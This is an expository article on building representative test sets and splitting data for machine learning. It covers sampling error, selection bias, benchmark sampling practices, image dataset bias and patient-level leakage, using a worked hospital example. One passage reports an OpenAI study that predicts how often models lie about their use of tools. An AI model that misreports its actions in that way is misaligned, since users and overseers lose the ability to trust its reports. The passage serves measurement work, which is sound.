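# Representative test sets and the division of data between training, validation and test

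## Training, validation and test sets, and what a test score estimates

In machine learning, a test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of a model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. Most published accuracy figures come from test sets. Such a figure is informative only if the test examples resemble the cases the model will be used on, and collecting such examples is harder than it looks. Putting examples in the test set also leaves fewer for training.

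The basic theory comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict an output from examples that pair an input, such as an email, with the right answer, or label, such as "spam". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions on the examples mostly agree with the labels. The developers already have the labels for these examples, and they want a model that also gets new inputs right. Accuracy on the training examples is poor evidence of that, because a flexible enough model can reach 100% by memorizing the labels.

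### The three sets

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, each for one stay by a different patient, with a label for whether the patient came back within 30 days. Having only one record per patient avoids the separate problems that related records cause in a split. The hospital's data team wants a classifier (a model that outputs a category) to predict this label for patients who are about to go home. The team shuffles the records and puts 8,000 in a training set, 1,000 in a validation set and 1,000 in a test set.

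The training algorithm fits the classifier's parameters on the 8,000 training records. The team uses the validation set to make other decisions, such as which type of model to use, how large to make it and when to stop training. It might train twenty versions on the same 8,000 records, score each on the validation records and keep the best. The winner's validation score is somewhat inflated, since a version can score highest partly because those particular records happened to suit it. So the team runs the winner on the last 1,000 records, which have had no influence on any decision, and reports that score. If 900 of the predictions are right, the measured accuracy is 0.9.

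Whether a set is a test set depends on how the team uses it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that if developers watch a subset to decide when to stop training, that subset is development data, whatever they call it. The word "validation" also means different things in different fields. In biomedical research, "external validation" means a check on another population or setting, which is much closer to a final test than to the tuning that machine-learning developers do on a validation set. The European Union's AI Act follows the machine-learning usage. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, validation data are used to evaluate a trained system and tune its "non-learnable parameters", and testing data are used for an independent evaluation. The Act also lets developers take the validation set from the training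 set, with either a fixed or a variable split.

### The population and true accuracy

The hospital already knows the outcomes of those 1,000 test stays. It wants to estimate how accurate the classifier will be for the patients it sends home over, say, the next two years. Those patients are the population, or target distribution, meaning the full set of cases, with their frequencies, that the team wants to learn about from the test score. The classifier's true accuracy is the share of the population that it classifies correctly.

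Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, write an image model's accuracy as the average p̄ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ over all N images that anyone could pass to the model, where pᵢ is 1 if the model classifies image i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The average can be weighted if some images turn up more often than others. Nobody can compute p̄ directly, because a camera could take at least 10^400 different 1,200-by-1,200-pixel pictures, by a very conservative estimate. Testers therefore average pᵢ over a sample of n images to get the measured accuracy.

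The usual theory assumes that the test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every draw from the population follows the same probabilities and no draw affects another. Mitchell (1997), in *Evaluating Hypotheses*, adds that the test examples must be independent of the model, which rules out scoring a model on its own training data. When both conditions hold, measured accuracy will be too high on some test sets and too low on others, but its average across many test sets will be close to the true accuracy.

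The assumption that training, test and future data come from the same population matters because models learn correlations whether or not they reflect causes. Suppose one ward, which treats frail patients, uses its own discharge form, and the classifier learns to predict a return whenever it finds that form in a record. The form doesn't cause patients to return, but as long as the assumption holds, the rule works equally well on the training records, the test records and future patients, and the test score is accurate. Once the ward changes its form, the old score no longer estimates how well the classifier will do on new patients. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that when the distributions are identical, the correlations in the training data are guaranteed to reappear in the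 test data with the same characteristics.

They also think that the assumption is broken "beyond repair" for generative AI, the systems that write text or code. People want these systems to handle tasks unlike anything in their training data, so they think the test examples should be deliberately different from the training examples. Their remedy is more competitions, and they may have an interest in it, since most of them work at Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Their objection seems right for open-ended systems, but it applies much less to a classifier like the hospital's, where future inputs should look like past ones.

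### Sampling error

Even a perfectly drawn test set gives a score that differs from the true accuracy by chance. Each test record is like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with probability a, the true accuracy. One toss has variance a(1 − a), and the average of n independent tosses has variance a(1 − a)/n. The standard error, the typical size of the chance difference, is the square root of that:

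standard error = √( a(1 − a) / n )

Since a is unknown, testers use the measured accuracy instead. For a = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or just under one percentage point. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95% of the time, so the hospital can report 90% with a range of roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. Mitchell, who gives the same formula for error rates, advises using it only for 30 examples or more. In one of his examples, a model gets 12 of 40 cases wrong, so the measured error is 30% and the interval for the true error runs from about 16% to 44%.

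The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many test records. The number a team needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect.

The formula applies to statements about a population. If the only question is how a model did on a fixed list of test items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and the interval above is too wide. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST staff analysed the results of 22 large language models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard science questions named GPQA-Diamond, they found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a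 benchmark score mean it as a statement about the population, often without realizing it.

### Bias

Sampling error is random and shrinks as the test set grows, but bias, which is a systematic difference between measured and true performance, does not shrink. Suppose the classifier is right for 95% of patients under 75 and 75% of older patients. Half the population is in each group, so the true accuracy is 85%. The 10,000 records, however, come from a site in a young town, where only a quarter of the patients are 75 or older, so the classifier will score 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90% on average. The table compares test sets of different sizes, all drawn at random from records like these.

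| Test records | Standard error (points) | 95% range around a score of 90% | Typical distance from the true 85% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 89.4% to 90.6% | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 89.8% to 90.2% | 5.0 |

With 100 records, the range is wide enough to include the true value. With 100,000, it is very narrow and misses the true value, so the team is more confident in an estimate that is no more accurate.

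This happens in practice, and it is easiest to measure in opinion polling, where the true answer sometimes becomes known later. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared surveys of American adults from early 2021 with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May. Another had only about 1,000 responses per wave but recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, and its 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate of the national rate was less accurate than a simple random sample of ten people would be on average.

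Their explanation is an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √( (N − n) / n ) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample and σ the standard deviation of the measured quantity. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having a high value. For the hospital, it is the correlation between a record being in the test set and the classifier getting that record right. Under random sampling ρ is typically about 1/√N, which cancels the N in the middle term and leaves the ordinary standard error. Anything much above that is bias. If the hospital's population is a million stays, the accuracy measured on a test set of 1,000 is off by five percentage points when ρ is only about 0.004, which is too small to notice by looking at the data.

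Goldman and Tsotsos apply the same arithmetic to image datasets, whose curators mostly collect pictures with search engines, and conclude that there is "little statistical foundation" for evaluating models on withheld test sets. Their mathematics doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They show that, without knowledge of how images got into the sample, the only guaranteed limit on the error is too loose to be useful. That is the worst case, and it doesn't follow that real test scores are typically far off. Their figure that a tester needs half the population to be within five points assumes a correlation ρ of 0.1, which a small sample from a huge population cannot reach. For 1,000 records out of a million, the maximum is about 0.03. But they are right that no one can work out ρ from the sample alone. Judging how biased a test set is requires outside information, such as a separate random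 sample or good knowledge of how the records were collected.

### In-distribution testing and the random split

A test set is in-distribution when its examples are drawn from the same population as the training data, by the same process. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines out-of-distribution evaluation as evaluation under a distribution that differs from the one represented during training. For the hospital, shuffled records from the same pool are in-distribution, while records from a hospital in another country are out-of-distribution.

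Testers often build out-of-distribution sets to find out how a model performs when the data change. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a set of 1,002 documents that belong to the categories of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents for training classifiers, but come from a different distribution. It can be hard to tell which data are out of distribution. Later researchers used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution material for classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, although its "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. They had no way to know this because the dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories.

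Which kind of test is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An in-distribution score estimates performance if conditions stay the same, while a score on deliberately different data gives some idea of performance if they change. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, comes to much the same view, that evaluators should choose a split to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

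When a pool of records is split at random, every record has the same chance of landing in the test set, so the training and test sets differ only by chance. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes a typical formulation, "we expect that a representative sample will be in each subset", as a sign of how closely people associate random selection with representativeness. A random subset represents the pool it was drawn from, but whether it also represents the population depends on how the records got into the pool. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training sets as having "holes" where kinds of cases are missing, such as absent breeds in a collection of cat and dog pictures. A random split leaves the same holes in the test set, so the test score doesn't include the errors the model would make on the missing cases.

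In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues tested language systems of the time on seven tasks. They compared scores from random splits with scores on new samples of similar text, such as articles from another news source or messages posted after the training data. The systems did worse on the new samples in all seven tasks, but the size of the drop varied widely. A program that tags words with their parts of speech eliminated 96.2% of a random baseline's errors on random splits and 92.7% on the new sample. For a system that detects whether two neighbouring words have changed places, the figure fell from 81% to 45%. Removing one component from the tagger lowered its score on random splits but raised it on the new sample, so the ranking of systems could change too.

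One could object that some of these new samples come from a different population. The tagger, for example, was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and its new sample came from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Søgaard and colleagues reply that any user would expect a news tagger to handle both, and that a simple classifier could barely distinguish the new text from the original held-out text. Both positions are reasonable, and which one is right depends on what the tagger's developers promised. Either way, the random split did not show them how the tagger would perform on the new text.

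### Two problems for anyone with one pool of data

If the hospital's pool of records misrepresents the population, the test score will be biased however carefully the team shuffles the records. Every record the team holds out also leaves one fewer for training.

Even with a perfect pool, holding out records for testing leaves fewer for training. A model fitted on 8,000 records is usually a little worse than the same kind of model fitted on 10,000, so a test score tends to understate what a model trained on the full dataset could achieve. Baygin and colleagues note that the effect is larger with an even split, where the model trains on only half the data. A small test set reduces this effect but makes the score noisier. *Supervised Classification* (2017) mentions the extreme case of a test set with one example, which always gives an error rate of 0 or 1. If the hospital moved 3,000 records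 from training to testing, the standard error would fall from 0.95 points to 0.47, but the classifier would have 5,000 training records instead of 8,000.

The team can partly solve this problem by training the chosen model again on all 10,000 records once it has its score. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that there is no reason to withhold the test set after that point. But Baygin and colleagues observe that the retrained model is a new one, with no untouched records left to test it on. The team has to assume that it is at least as good as the original model, which is usually safe.

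Dividing the data is harder when there is less of it. A team with ten million records can set aside 10,000 for testing and lose only a thousandth of its training data. With 300 records, a test set of 100 leaves only 200 for training and validation, and the standard error is still three percentage points at an accuracy of 90%.

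## Choosing a population and drawing a representative sample from it

The hospital's data team wants to know about the patients the hospital will discharge over the next two years, but it can't sample patients who haven't arrived yet. It has to sample a different population and hope that population is similar enough.

### Three populations a test set might stand for

People who build datasets usually have three populations to choose from. The first is the raw source, which for the hospital means every stay in its database, including duplicates and half-empty records. The second is what remains of the source after the builders remove the items they consider unusable. The third is the set of cases the model will be used on. A random sample from one of these represents that population but can badly misrepresent the other two.

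Suppose the database holds 15,000 stays, of which 6,000 began as emergencies and 9,000 were planned. The team deletes every record without a complete medication list. Staff fill in the list less reliably in emergencies, so the deletion removes 4,000 emergency stays and only 1,000 planned ones. If the classifier is right for 95% of planned stays and 75% of emergency stays, its accuracy is 91% on the 10,000 cleaned records and 87% on the raw ones. Then the hospital opens a larger emergency department, and emergencies rise to half of all stays. The classifier's accuracy in use is now 85%, but a random test set from the cleaned records will still give a score near 91%.

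Cleaning a dataset can remove many useful documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Russian search company Yandex, describes a search for web pages that helped to answer the questions in a test of factual knowledge. Only 35% of those pages were in the model's training data. Filters had removed another 24%, and the remaining 41% had never been in the raw collection. Documents held out from the training data could not include any of the missing 65%.

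Yandex also found that loss on held-out training documents was a poor guide to which model was better. Developers commonly score language models by this loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Yandex had used it to choose the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). To check the choice, it trained one model with the supposedly best batch size and another with half of it, on two trillion tokens (word fragments) each. The model with the halved batch did significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48.

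The team then ranked models by loss and by average benchmark score, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Agreement was only 42% when the validation set consisted of held-out training documents, compared with 87% for selected web documents, 93% for benchmark data and 94% for selected code.

Two of the high figures are weaker evidence than they look. The developers picked the code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks, and it isn't surprising that loss on benchmark data tracks benchmark scores. The 87% for web documents is better evidence, although the developers selected those too. The 42% for training documents is the most convincing of the four figures, because nobody selected those documents to fail. Loss on them is a good estimate of how well a model predicts the cleaned corpus, but the developers wanted to know something else. The difference mattered in practice,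 since the new validation sets raised the predicted best learning rate by about 60%.

### Ways of drawing the sample

Once the team has settled on a population, the safest way to draw from it is probability sampling, which selects members at random and gives each one a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. In the simplest version, all the chances are equal. In stratified sampling, the team divides the population into groups and samples at random within each. It might sample 500 emergency stays and 500 planned ones to get a decent estimate of accuracy for both. If emergencies make up 20% of stays in the population, the team weights the two accuracies 20 to 80 to compute the overall accuracy.

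The size of the population hardly affects the accuracy of a probability sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the cook has stirred well.

Convenience sampling means taking whatever is easiest to get, such as the records of the one ward that keeps them in a spreadsheet. Quota sampling divides the population into groups and fixes how many members to take from each, but fills the quotas non-randomly. For example, an interviewer might stop the first 50 women under 40 who walk past. With quotas for age and sex, the sample matches the population on those two variables but may differ from it on anything else. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, early comparisons found that well-run quota surveys were about as good as random ones. However, the random surveys in those comparisons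 had low response rates, and later studies found that the results of the two methods diverged as response rates rose.

Most benchmarks for language models don't use probability sampling. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They report that 27.0% used convenience sampling and 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. The first figure may be too low, because they also write that 12.3% used convenience sampling exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which adds up to 39.3%. The experts agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, but random sampling is still clearly a minority practice, and only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied on it alone. The most common approach, at 55.2%, was to define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it.

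Drawing questions from a convenient source can distort a score. For example, many benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem-setters therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

### Test sets drawn from real use

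Companies that already run a system can sample the requests people send to it. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the Russian technology company T-Tech, whose language models serve more than 200 internal applications, built a test set from a pool of about 100,000 queries covering one month.

A plain random sample was representative but contained many near-duplicates, because most requests came from a few templates in which an application inserts a customer's message or a document into a fixed prompt. The team therefore tried methods that favour variety. It measured diversity as the average difference in wording between pairs of prompts. To measure distance from real traffic, it compared four properties using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they diverge.

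| Sampling method | Diversity | Distance: model requested | Distance: prompt length | Distance: application | Distance: task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Most different prompts first | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Template-based | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

The template-based method, which the team adopted, groups near-identical prompts and picks varied examples within each group. Each group's share is proportional to the square root of its size, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. The distance for applications rises from 0.001 to 0.281, which doesn't quite fit Tsymboi and colleagues' claim that this is the only method that improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. The method is sensible if the aim is to find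 weaknesses, but the average score no longer estimates average quality on real traffic. Weighting each template by its true frequency would correct only part of this, because the choice within a template isn't random either.

The in-house set still gave the team information that a public one did not. After extra training on following instructions, their model's score rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on a public test of Russian chat prompts but fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on the in-house set. The fall is small enough that noise may explain part of it, but with only the public test, the team would have recorded clear progress on chat.

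*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a similar source, the logs of a retail chatbot that handles about 50,000 records a day. To check an automated grader, the chatbot's developers drew a stratified random sample of 12,980 records from these logs for people to label. They balanced the sample across categories, which is right for testing whether the grader works in every category. To estimate the grader's accuracy on an ordinary day's traffic, they would have to weight the categories by how often they occur.

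Real requests can also be unusable as test questions. When Yandex built a test from queries to its assistant, many had no clearly correct answer, so editors wrote new questions on the same topics. The editors could make a question harder if every model answered it correctly. Yandex's model scored 67.9% on this test and 86.5% on an easier one built from search queries and popular encyclopedia articles. Both tests started from what users ask about, but neither score measures the share of users' questions that the model answers correctly.

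OpenAI avoids the rewriting by replaying past conversations. The new model writes a fresh reply to each one, and an automated grader counts how often the replies contain some undesirable behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, to predict before release how often it will occur afterwards. OpenAI's study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at behaviours whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold between models. In 8 of 11 such cases, replay gave a smaller error than assuming the previous model's rates. It was also more accurate than estimates from deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases where the researchers could compare them. These are small numbers, but a sample of ordinary use is better suited to estimating ordinary rates than a collection of hard cases.

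Logs have selection problems too. OpenAI analyses only traffic from users who allow the company to use their data, and people who refuse may well ask about different things. Logs also contain only requests made to the old system, so they won't include any new kinds of request that a better model attracts.

### The argument that image test sets can't be representative

Goldman and Tsotsos think that most image tasks have no equivalent of a log to sample from. They argue that a random sample must be drawn from all the images a model might receive, and that there are too many of these to list.

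Some populations, such as "all photographs of household objects", can't be listed. A random sample needs a random procedure with known chances of selection, but it doesn't always need a list. A car manufacturer can't list the frames its cameras will record, but it can save frames at random moments from a fleet of cars on the road, and those frames will represent the fleet's driving in the period when they were saved.

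Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception when a tester collects every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of the images that the hospital will produce. A new scanner would be enough to make that assumption false. They add that using the collection as a sample for nearby hospitals also requires assuming that those hospitals' X-rays follow the same distribution, and that the sample is random only to the extent that its assumptions are true.

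Whether a tester can sample the population depends on how broad a claim the tester wants to make. Most people who buy a medical classifier want to know how well it will work at their own hospital, and that population can be sampled. A claim about vision in general, such as "this model recognizes dogs", covers a population that no one can sample.

Their next premise is that the usual way of collecting images amounts to quota sampling. Curators choose a set of classes, often decide how many images each should have, and then find images through search engines or take them with a camera. The comparison is fair for the best-known image collections, and if anything generous, because survey companies set their quotas from known population figures, while curators usually don't know how often each class occurs in the world.

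A quota sample gives reliable estimates only under four assumptions, and Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no one can verify them. It is easiest to see how strong they are by applying them to photographs of dogs:

- The variables that define the groups account for an item's chance of getting into the sample. Knowing that a picture shows a dog would have to be enough to predict its chance of selection, yet a sharp picture of a puppy is far more likely to reach the top of a search page than a blurred one of a dog behind a fence.
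- Selection within each group is close to random. Search engines rank results by relevance and popularity, so this is almost certainly false.
- A reliable outside source gives the size of each group. For images in general there isn't one, but a company with cameras in the field can count how often dogs appear.
- Items that never get into any sample resemble those that do. No one can check this for pictures that their owners never put online.

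So the premise is right for image sets from the web, with a partial exception for group sizes. A small random sample from real use would still give an estimate of the bias, but Goldman and Tsotsos warn against assuming that the bias will be the same in another domain.

They conclude that test scores from such sets carry no guarantee, and this follows from the premises. They say their argument applies only where someone must demonstrate that a failure rate is below a set threshold, as with safety-critical parts. A score without a guarantee may be good enough for ranking two photo-sorting programs.

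They recommend that evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring accuracy. But evaluators have to examine those decisions on some set of images, and if the set contains no dogs behind fences, they won't learn how the model handles them. Examining decisions may be a useful supplement to measuring accuracy, but it still requires a representative sample.

### How much a small correlation costs

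When there is no guarantee, it helps to know how large the error could plausibly be. Meng's formula, which Bradley and colleagues applied to vaccine surveys, gives the error as ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ. Meng uses it to calculate a biased sample's effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error.

Write f for n/N, the fraction of the population in the sample. The squared error of the biased sample is then ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ². For a random sample of m cases it is about σ²/m on average. Setting the two equal gives

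m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated ρ, the correlation between taking part in a large online survey and supporting Donald Trump, at about −0.005. If polls had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, with the same correlation, then m = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404. The sample would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400, with a margin of error of about five percentage points instead of the 0.06 for a random sample of 2.3 million. Even with a correlation of only 0.001, the effective size would be about 10,100.

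The same arithmetic applies to a test set. Suppose the hospital's population is a million stays, the classifier is right for 90% of them, and the team tests on 1%, or 10,000 records. With ρ = 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.015, so the measured accuracy is 91.5%. This bias is five times the standard error of a random sample of that size, which is 0.3 points. It arises if stays that the classifier gets right have a 1.02% chance of landing in the test set and stays that it gets wrong have a 0.85% chance. Deleting incomplete records could easily have a larger effect.

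Meng concludes more generally that the error, measured in units of the random-sampling standard error, grows with the square root of the population size, but this holds only if ρ stays the same as the population grows. For test sets drawn from enormous populations, it is easier to write the error as a(1 − a) × d, where a is the true accuracy and d is the gap between the two chances of inclusion, divided by the average chance. In the hospital's case d is about 0.17, and 0.09 × 0.17 ≈ 0.015. Drawing 10,000 records from a billion stays, with the same relative preference for easy ones, would leave d and the error unchanged while ρ fell to about 0.00016. The error of an image test set therefore depends on how strongly the collection method favours images that are easy for the model, and a larger population of images doesn't by itself make it worse.

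Weighting can reduce the error if the team knows the makeup of the population. In the test set from the young town, which has too few older patients, counting the two age groups equally brings the estimate down from 90% to the correct 85%. This works because the example assumes that older patients in the young town are as hard to classify as older patients elsewhere. If they are healthier, some bias remains. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that weighting can't make up for pictures that aren't online, because they have no chance of being included in a test set drawn from the web. Meng adds that unequal weights introduce errors of their own, and that weighting almost never brings ρ down to the level of a random sample.

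### The biases of image collections

Image sets are prone to several common biases. Source bias comes from the platform or search engine, which returns some pictures much more readily than others. Geographical bias arises when most pictures come from a few countries. Period bias appears as things such as clothing, cars and phones change after the collection date. Framing bias arises because photographers tend to put the object in the middle, in good light and from a standard angle. People also pose when they notice a camera, so a set of portraits may not represent faces in a crowd.

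In their classic study *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, most of which aimed at variety, to guess which collection a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. The different purposes of the collections explain some of this, since a few contained mostly street scenes or professional photographs. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had many side views, for instance, and another had many racing cars.

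They then tested how this affected accuracy. They trained classifiers to find pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without from each of six collections, and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The mean score was 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. On the other collections, the score fell by 73% for classifiers trained on Caltech-101, whose pictures are mostly of single objects, but by only 7% for those trained on PASCAL VOC, a more varied set.

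Classifiers didn't always score highest on test pictures from the collection they were trained on. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test pictures and an average of 33.9 on the other collections, because two of those were so easy. A change in score on a new test set therefore reflects both how well the training data carry over and how hard the new pictures are.

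Besides selection and framing, Torralba and Efros blame inconsistent labels and what they call negative set bias. A collection for detecting cars also needs pictures without cars, and these are only a tiny sample of everything that isn't a car. When they kept the target objects the same but drew the negative pictures from all six collections, detection scores on three of the collections fell by around 20%.

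These experiments used methods from before deep neural networks became standard in image recognition, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the drops. The basic finding has held up, though, because neural networks also lost accuracy on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, even though its makers followed the original procedure. T-Tech's conflicting chat scores are a similar result for language models.

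### Representing the right difficulty

Some benchmarks measure an ability, such as logical reasoning, for which there is no existing set of cases to sample, so their builders have to decide what the questions should represent. For *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that the true distribution is unknown and use Wikipedia's word frequencies as a stand-in. Their logic questions match those frequencies much more closely than earlier template-generated sets, some of which used fewer than 70 distinct words. The wider vocabulary is an improvement, but matching Wikipedia's word frequencies doesn't make the logic in the questions representative of any population.

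Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, propose describing a benchmark by how its questions are spread from easy to hard. This spread affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models both get 95% of easy questions right, but one gets 60% of hard questions right and the other 40%. On a benchmark with 90% easy questions, they score 91.5% and 89.5%, nearly a tie. If half the questions in real use are hard, they would get 77.5% and 67.5% of those questions right overall.

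To place questions on the scale, they use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer to σ(θ − b), where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 (not the standard deviation). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. For most benchmarks, they estimated these values from the answers of 12 language models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts per question, then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

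They compute two diagnostics from the result. The first, the difficulty distribution mismatch, is the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to match the intended distribution. Sun and colleagues prove that if the gap between two models changes by at most L for each unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the intended distribution by at most L times the mismatch. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a mismatch of 0.164, so with L = 0.5 one model's lead over another could be off by up to about eight percentage points. If the true lead is larger than L times the mismatch, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

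The other diagnostic is the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the scale without a question. An improvement that falls entirely within the gap may leave the score unchanged, even if the tester repeats the benchmark many times. This matters mainly to developers who use a benchmark to track a model's progress during training.

Of the 25 benchmarks in the study, 10 had a mismatch of at least 0.10 and 8 had a maximum gap of at least 0.10. The mismatch figures compare each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty, because no one had specified an intended distribution. Sun and colleagues justify this by proving that an even spread is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about where two models differ, and they claim only that it is a neutral default. Real requests are probably not spread evenly across difficulty levels, so a test set that represented them perfectly could still show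 a large mismatch.

The gaps partly reflect the number of questions. If 30 questions landed at random points on the scale, the longest gap would average about 0.13. The three yearly AIME sets, with 30 questions each, have longest gaps between 0.119 and 0.179, roughly what chance would produce. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is more clearly uneven, with a longest gap of 0.165 where chance would give about 0.035. Sun and colleagues rightly reply that a gap in a small benchmark still leaves part of the scale without questions, and they had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill some of the gaps. Three new questions per benchmark shortened the three longest gaps by about a third in total.

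The method is more useful to a tester who has real requests. The formulas work with any intended distribution, so the tester can estimate the difficulty of a random sample of those requests and measure the benchmark against the sample's distribution instead of an even spread.

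## Random splits that put related examples on both sides

The hospital's 10,000 records came from 10,000 different patients, so a shuffle could not put the same person on both sides of the split. Many datasets contain groups of related examples, such as ten articles about one earthquake, several scans of one patient, the frames of one video or measurements from successive days. A random split scatters these groups across the training and test sets, and a model can then get test examples right by memorizing related training examples. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training. The test examples are then no longer independent of the model, and the score overestimates how well the model will do on new groups.

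### How memorizing patients raises a score

Suppose a team has 10,000 brain scans, ten from each of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have a tumour, and all ten scans of a patient have the same label. The team writes a deliberately crude program that stores the training scans and gives each new scan the label of the most similar stored one.

The team shuffles the scans and puts 2,000 of them in the test set. For any test scan, the chance that all nine other scans of the same patient are also in the test set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. So the program almost always has another scan of the same head whose label it can copy. Two scans of one head usually look more alike than scans of two different heads, so the program scores close to 100%. For a new patient, the most similar stored scan belongs to someone else, and the copied label is right about half the time.

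If each patient has m scans and a random fraction q of all scans goes into the test set, the chance that a test scan has another scan from the same patient in the training set is 1 − q^(m−1). When q is 0.2, that chance is 80% with two scans per patient and 96% with three.

Real classifiers usually learn something about tumours as well. Suppose one is right for 80% of new patients, and also matches half of the test scans to a patient from the training set and always labels those correctly. It scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% on the random split. If the team instead puts all the scans of 800 patients in the training set and all those of the other 200 in the test set, the classifier scores about 80%, its accuracy on new patients.

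The patient-level score is less precise than you would expect from the number of test scans, because a classifier tends to get all of one patient's scans right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the 2,000 test scans give only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.9.

### The effect in medical images

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured this on a public collection of 3,064 scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They trained four standard image-recognition networks in two ways, once with each patient's scans kept together and once with the scans shuffled individually. The two splits had the same sizes and the same number of scans of each tumour type. All four networks scored higher on the shuffled scans, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage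 points. ResNet50 got 98.2% with shuffled scans and 93.9% with each patient's scans kept together, so its error rate was more than three times as high on new patients as on the random split. The collection contained no exact duplicates, so deleting copies would not have helped.

The two splits also differ in which scans the networks train on, so Li and Oluwadare ran a second experiment with a fixed test set. They added to the training set either other scans of the test patients or scans of other patients with the same type of tumour. Only one of their five planned statistical tests showed a clear advantage for the test patients' own scans. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of a patient's identity from that of other things the patient's scans share, such as scanner settings. Which of these the networks used hardly matters for estimating how well the classifier does on new patients,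 since neither carries over to them.

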